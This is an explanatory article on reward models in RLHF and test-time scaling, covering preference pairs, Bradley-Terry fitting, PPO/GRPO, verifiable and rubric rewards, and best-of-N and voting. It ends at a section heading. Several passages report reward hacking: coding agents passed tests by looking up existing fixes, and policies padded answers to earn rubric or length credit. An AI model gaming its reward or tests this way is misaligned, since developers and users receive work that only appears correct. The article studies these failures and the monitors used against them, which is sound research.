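# Reward models in training and at test time: human feedback and test-time scaling in language and multimodal models

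## What are reinforcement learning from human feedback, reward models and test-time scaling?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Further training pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

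Developers can also use the same scores after training. They can have the model write several answers to a question, score each one and show the user only the highest-scoring answer. This is a form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation on each question to get a better answer.

RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still being updated, Lambert (2025) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text from the web.

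### Prompts, responses and preference pairs

Suppose a user pastes a long forum post into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The user's text is the prompt, and the summary is the response. A language model writes its response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). It normally picks each token at random according to probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can lead to many different summaries. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The word comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. A response sampled from the policy during training is called a rollout.

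Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, and the paper includes some of the pairs of summaries that labellers judged. In one post, a dog owner complains that the local fleas have become resistant to the usual treatments. Only a medicine called Comfortis still works, and the owner has read that some dogs react badly to it. Summary A includes a request for a lasting treatment that will not harm the dogs, but wrongly lists Comfortis among the treatments the fleas resist. Summary B describes Comfortis as a stopgap, which is closer to the post, but leaves out the worry about harm.

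Neither summary is clearly right. The labellers' instructions put the most weight on whether a summary captures the essence of the post, followed by clarity and accuracy, with no fixed rules for trading these off. If a labeller picks B, that choice creates a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, a chosen response (B) and a rejected response (A).

Labellers can compare two examples instead of giving each an absolute score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that comparing is easier for people in some domains, and that the comparisons are just as useful for learning what people want.

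### Fitting a reward model

A reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model. Developers swap the layer that predicts the next token for a small one that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. Since the labellers only made choices and never supplied a score, the fitting needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

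P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives Summary B a score of 2 and Summary A a score of 1, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that a labeller picks B is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

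The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both would not change it, so a score on its own has no fixed meaning. To set a reference point, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in the dataset averaged zero.

Training consists of lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the labellers' choices:

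loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all preference pairs

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose B and 1.31 if the labeller chose A. The loss is therefore largest when the model confidently gives the rejected summary the higher score. For another pair in Stiennon and colleagues' paper, about a bride's worries over dress shopping, four labellers chose one summary and three chose the other. The score gap that best fits this split is log(4/3), or about 0.29, which is small because the labellers were almost evenly divided.

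Labellers don't choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. In the model, the chance that someone picks the lower-scored option shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores grows, but people misread and misclick even when the better option is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted probability at 95%. Labellers also disagree with each other. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that their labellers agreed about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on data from some of the labellers predicted 72.4% of those labellers' choices and 69.6% of the other labellers' choices. The small drop suggests that the scores capture something the labellers shared, although they all worked from the same instructions.

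### The RLHF objective

With a reward model in hand, the developer can train the policy. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters. The goal is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The term E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, the average score of the policy π's responses to the training prompts. If this were the only term, the algorithm would train the policy to get high scores in any way it could.

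The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting point π₀, usually a model already trained on human-written examples. It is the average, over many responses sampled from π, of the logarithm of a ratio, which is the response's probability under π divided by its probability under π₀. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

The constant β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If training has made a summary ten times as likely as before, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.05 the penalty is about 0.12 points of reward. Stiennon and colleagues used this value of β for their final policies. The larger policy moved a long way from the original model, to a KL divergence of 14, but its average penalty was only 0.7 points.

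They give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses varied, whereas training on reward alone could collapse them into a single type. It also keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. A reward model fitted to ordinary summaries has little basis for scoring very strange ones.

Lambert explains that RLHF differs from most reinforcement learning because the model receives one reward for a whole response. The algorithm that adjusts the model must use that one number to change the probabilities of many tokens. Two algorithms are common in the literature.

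*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes tokens more likely when the result was better than expected and less likely when it was worse. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected result. PPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, for example to the range 0.8 to 1.2, which removes the incentive to change the policy too much in one update. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the method scored an average of 0.82 (normalised) with this clipping and −0.39, worse than a random policy, with no clipping or penalty.

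*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which saves a good deal of computation by dropping the value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. Training then makes responses that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Not every method still uses the KL penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, omits it from the objective. Its reward comes from a fixed rule, so the penalty isn't needed to keep outputs close to a reward model's training data, which is one of the two reasons for using it.

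### Verifiable, proxy and true reward

A verifiable reward is a score that a rule or program computes without a learned judge. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the simplest version, a reward of 1 if the response matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) To train on such rewards, GRPO takes several responses to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a policy answers an arithmetic question four times and gets it right once. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer counts as +1.73 and each wrong one as −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the policy gets no signal from that question.

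Little about a summary can be verified this way. A program can check that it stays under 48 tokens, the limit in the Reddit experiments, but no simple program can check that it adequately describes the dog owner's problem. RLHF therefore needs a learned reward model. In *Sailing AI by the Stars*, a survey of methods that learn from rewards, Wu (2025) points out that a broad definition of reward models would include fixed rules, but follows the older literature in using the term only for learned ones.

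The proxy reward is the score that the reward model gives. The true reward is the quality that the score stands for, in this case how good the summary is according to the people it is meant for. Researchers can compute the proxy reward as often as they like, but estimating the true reward requires asking people.

A reward model's scores can differ from human preferences. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve existing summaries with small edits, then checked whether other people and the reward models preferred the edited versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, because it was biased towards longer summaries. A policy trained against such a score can earn reward by writing longer summaries, whether or not they are better. If the policy is optimised far enough against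 the score, the true reward starts to fall, which researchers call overoptimisation.

### Test-time scaling

Training changes the policy's parameters once, and every later response benefits. Test-time scaling uses extra computation on each question to get a better answer, without changing the parameters. The simplest version that uses a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N responses, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring. For the flea post, the chatbot might write sixteen summaries and show the owner only the one that scored highest.

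*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) classifies best-of-N as parallel sampling. It also covers tree search, repeated correction over several turns, and long chains of thought, in which the model writes out extended reasoning before it answers. Only some of these methods need a reward model at test time. Long chains of thought depend on rewards during training, since developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to teach a model to reason at length, and this training makes the extra computation at test time worthwhile.

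### Early history

Lambert traces the approach back to TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions one by one and a reward model learned from their scores. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to large neural networks in 2017, training agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a new behaviour such as a backflip. The researchers used the reward model only for training. They kept collecting comparisons while the agent learned, and found that this stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

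Stiennon and colleagues used reward models in both ways in their 2020 work on summarisation. They released almost 65,000 comparisons and trained policies with PPO. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only from examples. They also tried best-of-N with the same kind of reward model, drawing up to 512 summaries per post, and described it as "a simple alternative to reinforcement learning". Best-of-N required no further training, while reinforcement learning for the larger policy took roughly 320 GPU-days. Some best-of-N summaries also went to the labellers and became training data for later reward models.

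Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general instructions to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked four to nine responses per prompt, giving 6 to 36 preference pairs for each prompt. Labellers preferred the responses of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The team used the reward model mainly for PPO training, but also used its scores to choose their supervised model and to choose between introductory prompts that two authors had written for GPT-3. This loosely resembles best-of-N, but selects among models and prompts rather than responses. OpenAI then said that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

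Much of the training for mathematics and code has since moved to verifiable rewards. According to Lambert, the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" dates from the Tülu 3 project of late 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made the method famous. Learned reward models are still used alongside it. The last stage of R1's training, for example, combined verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a new test for reward models, *REWARDBENCH 2*, ran more than 100 models through it, and checked its results against both uses of reward models, best-of-N sampling and PPO training.

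## Why is the same reward model now wanted for both training and inference?

A reward model can score a response whether or not the policy is still in training. Wu organizes a survey around this fact, grouping RLHF, reward-guided decoding and post-hoc correction under the name "learning from rewards" and sorting them by when the reward is used. In reward-guided decoding, the reward model scores partial responses to guide the choice of the next token or step. In post-hoc correction, the model revises a finished response based on feedback.

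The methods in this grouping share a component, but that does not mean one trained reward model can serve them all, because some take their rewards from fixed rules. Some developers do build a single model for several uses. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, argued that growing interest in RLHF and test-time scaling created a need for reward models that handle images and video, for which preference data was scarce. They used their model for PPO training, best-of-N selection and data cleaning.

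There are four arguments for using reward models in both training and inference: judging an answer is often easier than producing it, preference data is expensive, test-time computation can improve a model after pretraining, and a user can devote far more computation to one question than a developer can during training. Only the cost of preference data is a reason to use the same reward model for both. The other three are reasons to have some judge at each stage.

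### Judging is often easier than producing

Checking a filled-in sudoku grid takes much less time than solving the puzzle. If judging an answer is also easier than producing one for language models, a policy that often fails at a task can improve with help from a judge no more capable than itself. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes this as the working premise of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, best-of-N and test-time scaling.

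*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes computational, factual and aesthetic versions of the gap between judging an answer and producing one. The sudoku is a computational case. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a checker can also find solutions by testing one candidate after another, so the gap is only a matter of how much computation the search takes. Best-of-N is this kind of search, with candidates generated by the policy.

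The factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. Davidson and colleagues measured it by teaching eight open models 150 invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained each model on paraphrases of the facts, then asked it both to name the cure and to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them, and the gap usually closed with more training. The gap reopened when training moved on to unrelated facts, because the models lost recall faster than recognition.

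GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern when tested on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor recognise the answer when they had very little data about an event, could only recognise it when they had somewhat more, and could do both when they had plenty. So for facts, a judge of the same ability as the policy helps most when the amount of data is in the middle range.

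There is less evidence for the aesthetic gap, because nobody can measure prose quality objectively. Davidson and colleagues note that language models can prefer stronger models' outputs to their own without being able to match them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* argues informally that the gap is wider in creative work, where an output must be both good and new. It also warns that selecting with an approximate judge raises the expected quality of the output but doesn't guarantee a good one.

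Judging an answer isn't always easier than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tested models on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The models were much better at picking the right option from a list than at answering unaided. But when they had to decide whether a single answer was right, without a reference answer, they were only about as accurate as when they produced answers themselves. This matters for best-of-N because a batch of samples, unlike a multiple-choice list, may not contain a right answer.

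Outdated facts cause a different problem. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models to replace an old answer with a new one, the models produced the new answer but accepted both as correct. A judge like this can't help a user choose between a current response and an outdated one.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that coding agents, which are models that write and edit software over many steps, now produce complex programs easily, and that checking those programs reliably has become harder than writing them, the reverse of the usual situation. This is partly because people often can't say everything they want from a program until they see one that lacks it. The team also built a judge to screen training tasks and compared its decisions with human annotations. The judge's F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, reached 95% for deciding whether a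 task's instructions were clear, but only 81% for deciding whether the tests matched the instructions.

### Reusing expensive preference data

Wu describes human feedback, such as Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries, as resource-intensive and hard to extend to new domains. Once a developer has paid for the comparisons and trained a reward model, reusing it to select answers requires no new labels, only the computation to generate and score the candidates.

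This argument has weakened as language models have taken over much of the labelling. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 preference pairs that another of the company's models judged. The judging model compared each pair four times, with the order of the responses randomised, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference in score.

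An existing language model can also act as the judge directly. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that judging cost about $12 in total for a 50-step training run on a small model. The run still depended on human experts, who had curated an average of seven criteria for each of its 402 prompts.

Cost can also be a reason to use different judges for training and inference. Training may require scores for millions of responses, which favours a cheap judge, while a user with one important question can use a slower and more accurate one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the price of strong judges as part of the reason training against weak ones remains common.

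### Spending computation after training

For years, developers improved language models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more text. Wu describes a shift towards post-training and test-time scaling.

Extra samples help because a model that usually gets a question wrong may sometimes get it right. If each response independently has a 30% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of eight is correct is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. Researchers call this probability "coverage" or "pass@N". A user who receives one of the eight at random still gets a correct answer only 30% of the time. A perfect judge, which always picks a correct response when there is one, would raise that to 94%, and a real judge usually achieves a rate between the two.

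Some questions don't need a reward model to choose among responses. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times and returns the most common final answer. Voting this way raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, from 77.9% to 86.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a number. It works only when separate responses can reach the same answer. Sixteen summaries of the flea post would probably all differ, so the chatbot would need another way to choose one.

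Developers and users also divide their compute budgets differently. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, drawing 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million responses in total. Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 512 responses per post when they tested best-of-N, and drawing that many per question would have multiplied DeepSeek's total by 32. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) used only eight samples per prompt, but each could run to 65,536 tokens, and the training ran on 64 high-end GPUs.

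A lawyer with one important contract to review could reasonably pay for hundreds of attempts at it, but for common requests it is better to spend the money on training.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the case for verifiable rewards

Reasoning models are the best evidence that a learned reward model may be unnecessary for either training or inference. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with two equally weighted, rule-based rewards. One was for a correct answer, which a program checked against the known solution or by running test cases, and the other was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses also grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches within a single response, so it used more computation at test time without a reward model to guide it.

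*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks, whether they score the final outcome or each step. The team had observed that these models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them would also take substantial computation and complicate training.

A model can exploit verifiable rewards too. The Qwen Team found that some of its coding agents passed tests during training by looking up the existing fix instead of working it out. Attempts that looked up the fix made up 4.3% of the total and passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. The team needed learned judgement to make the test-based reward reliable, so it added a judge to filter out poor tasks and a monitor to watch how agents reached their solutions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the rate of hacked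 solutions then fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the rate of legitimate solutions rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

### Tasks without a checker

As with summaries, no program can check the quality of essays, advice or web design, or of answers to many questions about images, such as what makes a photograph unsettling. Comparing a response with a list of approved answers doesn't solve the problem, because so many different responses could be acceptable. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* finds that language models struggle to write out a complete set of acceptable answers, even where judging a given answer is easy.

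DeepSeek used learned reward models of helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, because it found that training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

Over the final round of reinforcement learning, scores on two chat benchmarks rose from 62.1 to 87.6 (AlpacaEval 2.0) and from 75.6 to 92.3 (ArenaHard), while accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. An earlier round, focused on reasoning, had improved mathematics much more than chat.

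These results suggest that preference rewards added something verifiable rewards had not, but they don't isolate the effect of the reward models, because the final round used both kinds of reward. Both chat benchmarks also use a language model as the judge, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to label the helpfulness data. Some of the gain on ArenaHard may therefore reflect training towards that style of judging.

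The report names writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build, and calls large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They cite their own tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. The result fits the view that progress is slower where nobody can compute a reliable reward. It doesn't establish that the lack of a reliable reward is the cause, because open-ended research projects are also longer and messier than most verifiable tasks.

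### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response, much like a teacher's marking scheme. It offers a middle way between a fixed rule and a single overall score. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define the reward as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is the score of response y on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. A language model usually assigns the scores, though a program can check some of the criteria.

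Suppose a rubric for the flea post gives 3 points for saying that Comfortis still works and 2 for mentioning the owner's worry about harm to the dogs. Summary A meets only the second criterion and scores 2, while Summary B meets only the first and scores 3. Swapping the weights would reverse the result. The rubric makes the trade-off between the two criteria visible, but someone still has to choose the weights.

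Shan and Shao distinguish rubrics written for a particular prompt from a constitution, a set of general principles that applies to every prompt. They argue that rubrics are easier to interpret and control than a conventional reward model's single score. Their survey also covers rubric methods for vision-language models and audio.

Criteria can help with visual design, where tests cover only part of what people want. For web pages, the Qwen Team's judge scores function, visual quality, layout and ease of use separately. The team found that judges that only read the code could be exploited with longer outputs, so it built one that opens the page in a browser and interacts with it.

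A policy can still learn to satisfy a rubric without giving better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong language model to judge whether its answers met the rubric's criteria. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three frontier models on a separate panel rejected.

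| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits rejected, medical | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 83% medical, 76% science | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

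Training with a better judge didn't solve the whole problem. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges asked for an overall verdict without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, so a policy could gain points by adding more. The overall verdicts also came from language models, so human readers might disagree with them.

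Researchers are trying to improve both the rubrics and the judges. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) combines 20 to 30 narrow criteria into two to five broader ones, each of which the judge marks as met or not met. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains the judge before using it to train the policy. Several frontier models score sample responses against the rubric, and the judge must match their median score on each criterion, which gives its training a verifiable reward.

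### What laboratories use in 2026

Reports from three Chinese developers show learned judges in use alongside verifiable rewards. Practice at American laboratories may differ.

Zhipu's *GLM-5* report (2026) describes mixing three reward sources for general tasks such as writing, translation and role-play. Rules are precise, but cover only what a developer can express as a rule. Outcome reward models, which score only the finished response, give consistent scores and make training efficient, but are more open to reward hacking. Generative reward models, which can write out an evaluation before giving a score, are harder to exploit but less consistent. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that this resistance to exploitation depends heavily on how strong the judge is.

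The Qwen Team matches the reward to the coding task. It uses tests for ordinary software problems, rubrics for web pages and feedback from real users for everyday agent work. For long projects, another agent inspects the finished code. The team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy improves, so developers must keep updating it. If so, it would be hard to build one reward model and reuse it indefinitely.

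DeepSeek has moved furthest from the conventional reward model, which outputs only a number. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company has stopped using such models. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model guided by rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this requires only a small set of human annotations.

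A model trained this way could also choose among its own answers at test time, without a separate reward model. But the judge and the policy would probably share blind spots, so the model may tend to accept the same false claims it often writes.

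## What does test-time scaling consist of in practice?

A developer can spend extra computation on a question by letting the model reason for longer, sampling several answers, searching step by step, asking for revisions or running several agents at once. Some of these methods need a reward model at test time. Others depend on rewards that the policy received in training. A simple majority vote among sampled answers doesn't require a model to score them.

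| Method | What the extra computation produces | Where the judging takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | More intermediate steps in one response | In training, usually through verifiable rewards |
| Majority vote | Several independent responses | Nowhere; a program counts matching answers |
| Best-of-N and score-weighted vote | Several independent responses | At use time, in a reward model |
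| Guided search | Many candidate steps, few of which survive | At use time, in a reward model that scores steps |
| Revision | Successive versions of an answer | In training, if the policy learns to revise, and often again at use time to choose a version |
| Several agents | Parallel work on one task | At use time, usually in the agent that combines the results |

### Longer reasoning in one response

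A reasoning model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again within one response, and each extra token adds computation. No reward model has to run while it does this, because the scoring took place during training. Even in training, DeepSeek's rewards for R1 ignored the intermediate steps, as Raschka (2026) points out in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*.

The gain from each extra token shrinks as responses get longer. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), which introduced this feature in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reports that accuracy on mathematics questions rose logarithmically with the number of thinking tokens. Each doubling adds about the same number of points, so going from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

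Bigger problems also need more tokens. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how many. They tested five small reasoning models that DeepSeek had derived from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four kinds of puzzle: adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. The puzzles ranged from 2 items to 500. Among correct answers, the average length followed a power law in the puzzle's size n:

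tokens ≈ A · n^α

For finding an item in a list, α was between 0.52 and 0.57, so doubling the list multiplied the tokens by 1.43 to 1.48. Accuracy fell much more steeply, decaying roughly as e^(−n/ν) towards a floor, where ν indicates how large a puzzle the model can handle. On addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest.

Larger models could therefore solve larger puzzles, but they didn't consistently use fewer tokens. Laber and colleagues suggest this may be because developers reward correct answers but not short ones. Newer models give that explanation some support. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says its November 2026 models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. The flat result in DeepSeek's family may reflect how DeepSeek trained those models, and the team tested no other family.

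### Effort settings

Developers now offer longer reasoning as a setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, come in three sizes, and Raschka counts five or six effort settings for each. Raschka loosely compares the choice of size to the amount of computation used in training, and the effort setting to the amount used on the question.

The settings in OpenAI's *Model guidance* run from none through low, medium, high and xhigh to max, which OpenAI recommends keeping for the hardest work. According to the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), max gives the model more time to explore alternatives, run checks and revise its approach. The policy does this checking itself, so a higher setting doesn't imply that a separate reward model is being used.

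A higher effort setting doesn't always improve the answer. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents organise scattered information into hierarchies, compared effort settings for GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle-sized model. High effort used 12% more tokens and lowered the average score by 1.0 points, which was within the margin of error. But if scores rise with the logarithm of tokens, a 12% increase would add little even if longer reasoning helped.

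### Choosing among parallel answers

When responses end in a short final answer, the system can replace best-of-N with a majority vote or with a score-weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all responses with the same answer.

These methods can disagree. Suppose a policy answers a mathematics question eight times, and a reward model scores each response from 0 to 1:

| Final answer | Scores | Number of votes | Highest score | Total score |
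|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A majority vote returns 12, best-of-N returns 20 and a score-weighted vote returns 15. Best-of-N can select a correct answer that the policy rarely gives, but a single inflated score can also decide the outcome. The weighted vote protects against this because an answer needs either several good scores or one that outweighs all the others to win.

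With more samples, a majority vote settles on the answer the policy gives most often, whether or not that answer is right. A large vote will almost always be right if the policy gives the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 20% of the time, but it will almost always be wrong if the policy gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 25% of the time.

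### Coverage and selection

The general formula for coverage is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is the chance that a single response is correct. With p = 0.1 and N = 16, coverage is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. The user benefits only if the judge finds the right answer. On average, fewer than two of the sixteen responses are correct, and the judge must rank one of them above all the wrong ones. If it manages this 60% of the time when there is a correct response to find, the user gets a correct answer 49% of the time. That is still far better than 10%, but improving the judge would now help more than drawing extra samples.

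Coverage can also make a policy look more capable than it is. On a multiple-choice question with four options, sixteen random guesses include the correct answer 99% of the time.

The formula applies to one question at a time. A benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, so its average coverage can keep rising long after the easy questions are covered. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of answering correctly with each sample on half of the questions and a 0.1% chance on the rest. Sixteen samples cover nearly all of the first half and almost none of the second, for an average of 51%. With 1,000 samples, the average reaches 82%.

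In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) observed such a climb in real models, drawing up to 10,000 samples per problem. An exponentiated power law often fitted coverage well, with coverage ≈ exp(a·N^b), where N is the number of samples and a and b are estimated separately for each model and task. On competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000.

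Selection improved much less than coverage as the number of samples grew. On MATH problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. The team selected answers by majority vote, best-of-N with a learned reward model, and a score-weighted vote. The method that gained the most over the same range rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

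A rare correct answer can't win a majority vote, which explains part of the gap, but a reward model could in principle pick it out. When the researchers read 105 of the model's correct solutions to easier word problems, they found that over 90% used sound reasoning, even on problems the model seldom got right, so a better reward model would have had sound reasoning to detect. The one in the experiment had scored well on a benchmark for judging reasoning, but it still wasn't good enough to search through thousands of samples.

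When a program can check the answers, more coverage means more solved problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Brown and colleagues also compared the costs of two models running the same agent software. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

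The 56% figure counts an issue as solved if any attempt passes the tests used for grading. A developer with a new bug usually has no such tests. Tests can also be wrong. The team found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same code.

With a better judge, results can keep improving over more samples before they level off. Using computation equivalent to 256 samples and a learned scoring model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Anthropic found that selecting answers with the scoring model kept improving results beyond the limits of a majority vote. On some tasks, however, combining answers still gains much less than choosing the best one would. In *InfoOrgBench*, combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra took three times the tokens, but a consensus lowered the average score by 0.2 points and a majority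 vote raised it by only 0.5. Using the reference answer to choose the best of the three runs would have added 4.5 points. The experiment didn't include a learned reward model, so it doesn't show how much of that gain an existing one would achieve.

Laber and colleagues' results suggest that the computation needed for repeated sampling can grow quickly as problems get larger. If we ignore the floor in their formula and use the smallest model's ν of 26 for addition, the model would add 50 numbers correctly roughly 15% of the time and 100 numbers roughly 2% of the time. Assuming that repeated attempts succeed independently, reaching 90% coverage would take about 14 samples for the shorter list and about 100 for the longer one. Each sample would also be longer, and the judge would have to find a correct answer among many more wrong ones.

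### Diminishing returns from higher scores

Many responses aren't simply right or wrong, and for these the useful question is how much better the selected one is. Suppose the reward model's scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected highest score then depends on N:

| Responses drawn | Expected highest score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
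| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 2.34 |

The first three extra responses add about one standard deviation. The next 12 add 0.74, and the 48 after that add just under 0.6. Each extra response takes as much compute to generate as the first, so for ordinary requests the gains from best-of-N soon become too small to justify the compute.

These are gains in proxy reward. If the proxy and true rewards are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain in true reward is half as large, or about 0.88 standard deviations with 16 responses. Drawing 64 responses raises this to 1.17, while keeping 16 but using a reward model with a correlation of 0.7 raises it to 1.24. Under these assumptions, the better reward model therefore helps more than quadrupling the number of samples. The assumptions are optimistic at large N, where real reward models can favour responses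 that score well because of an error, and true quality may start to fall.

### Search over partial answers

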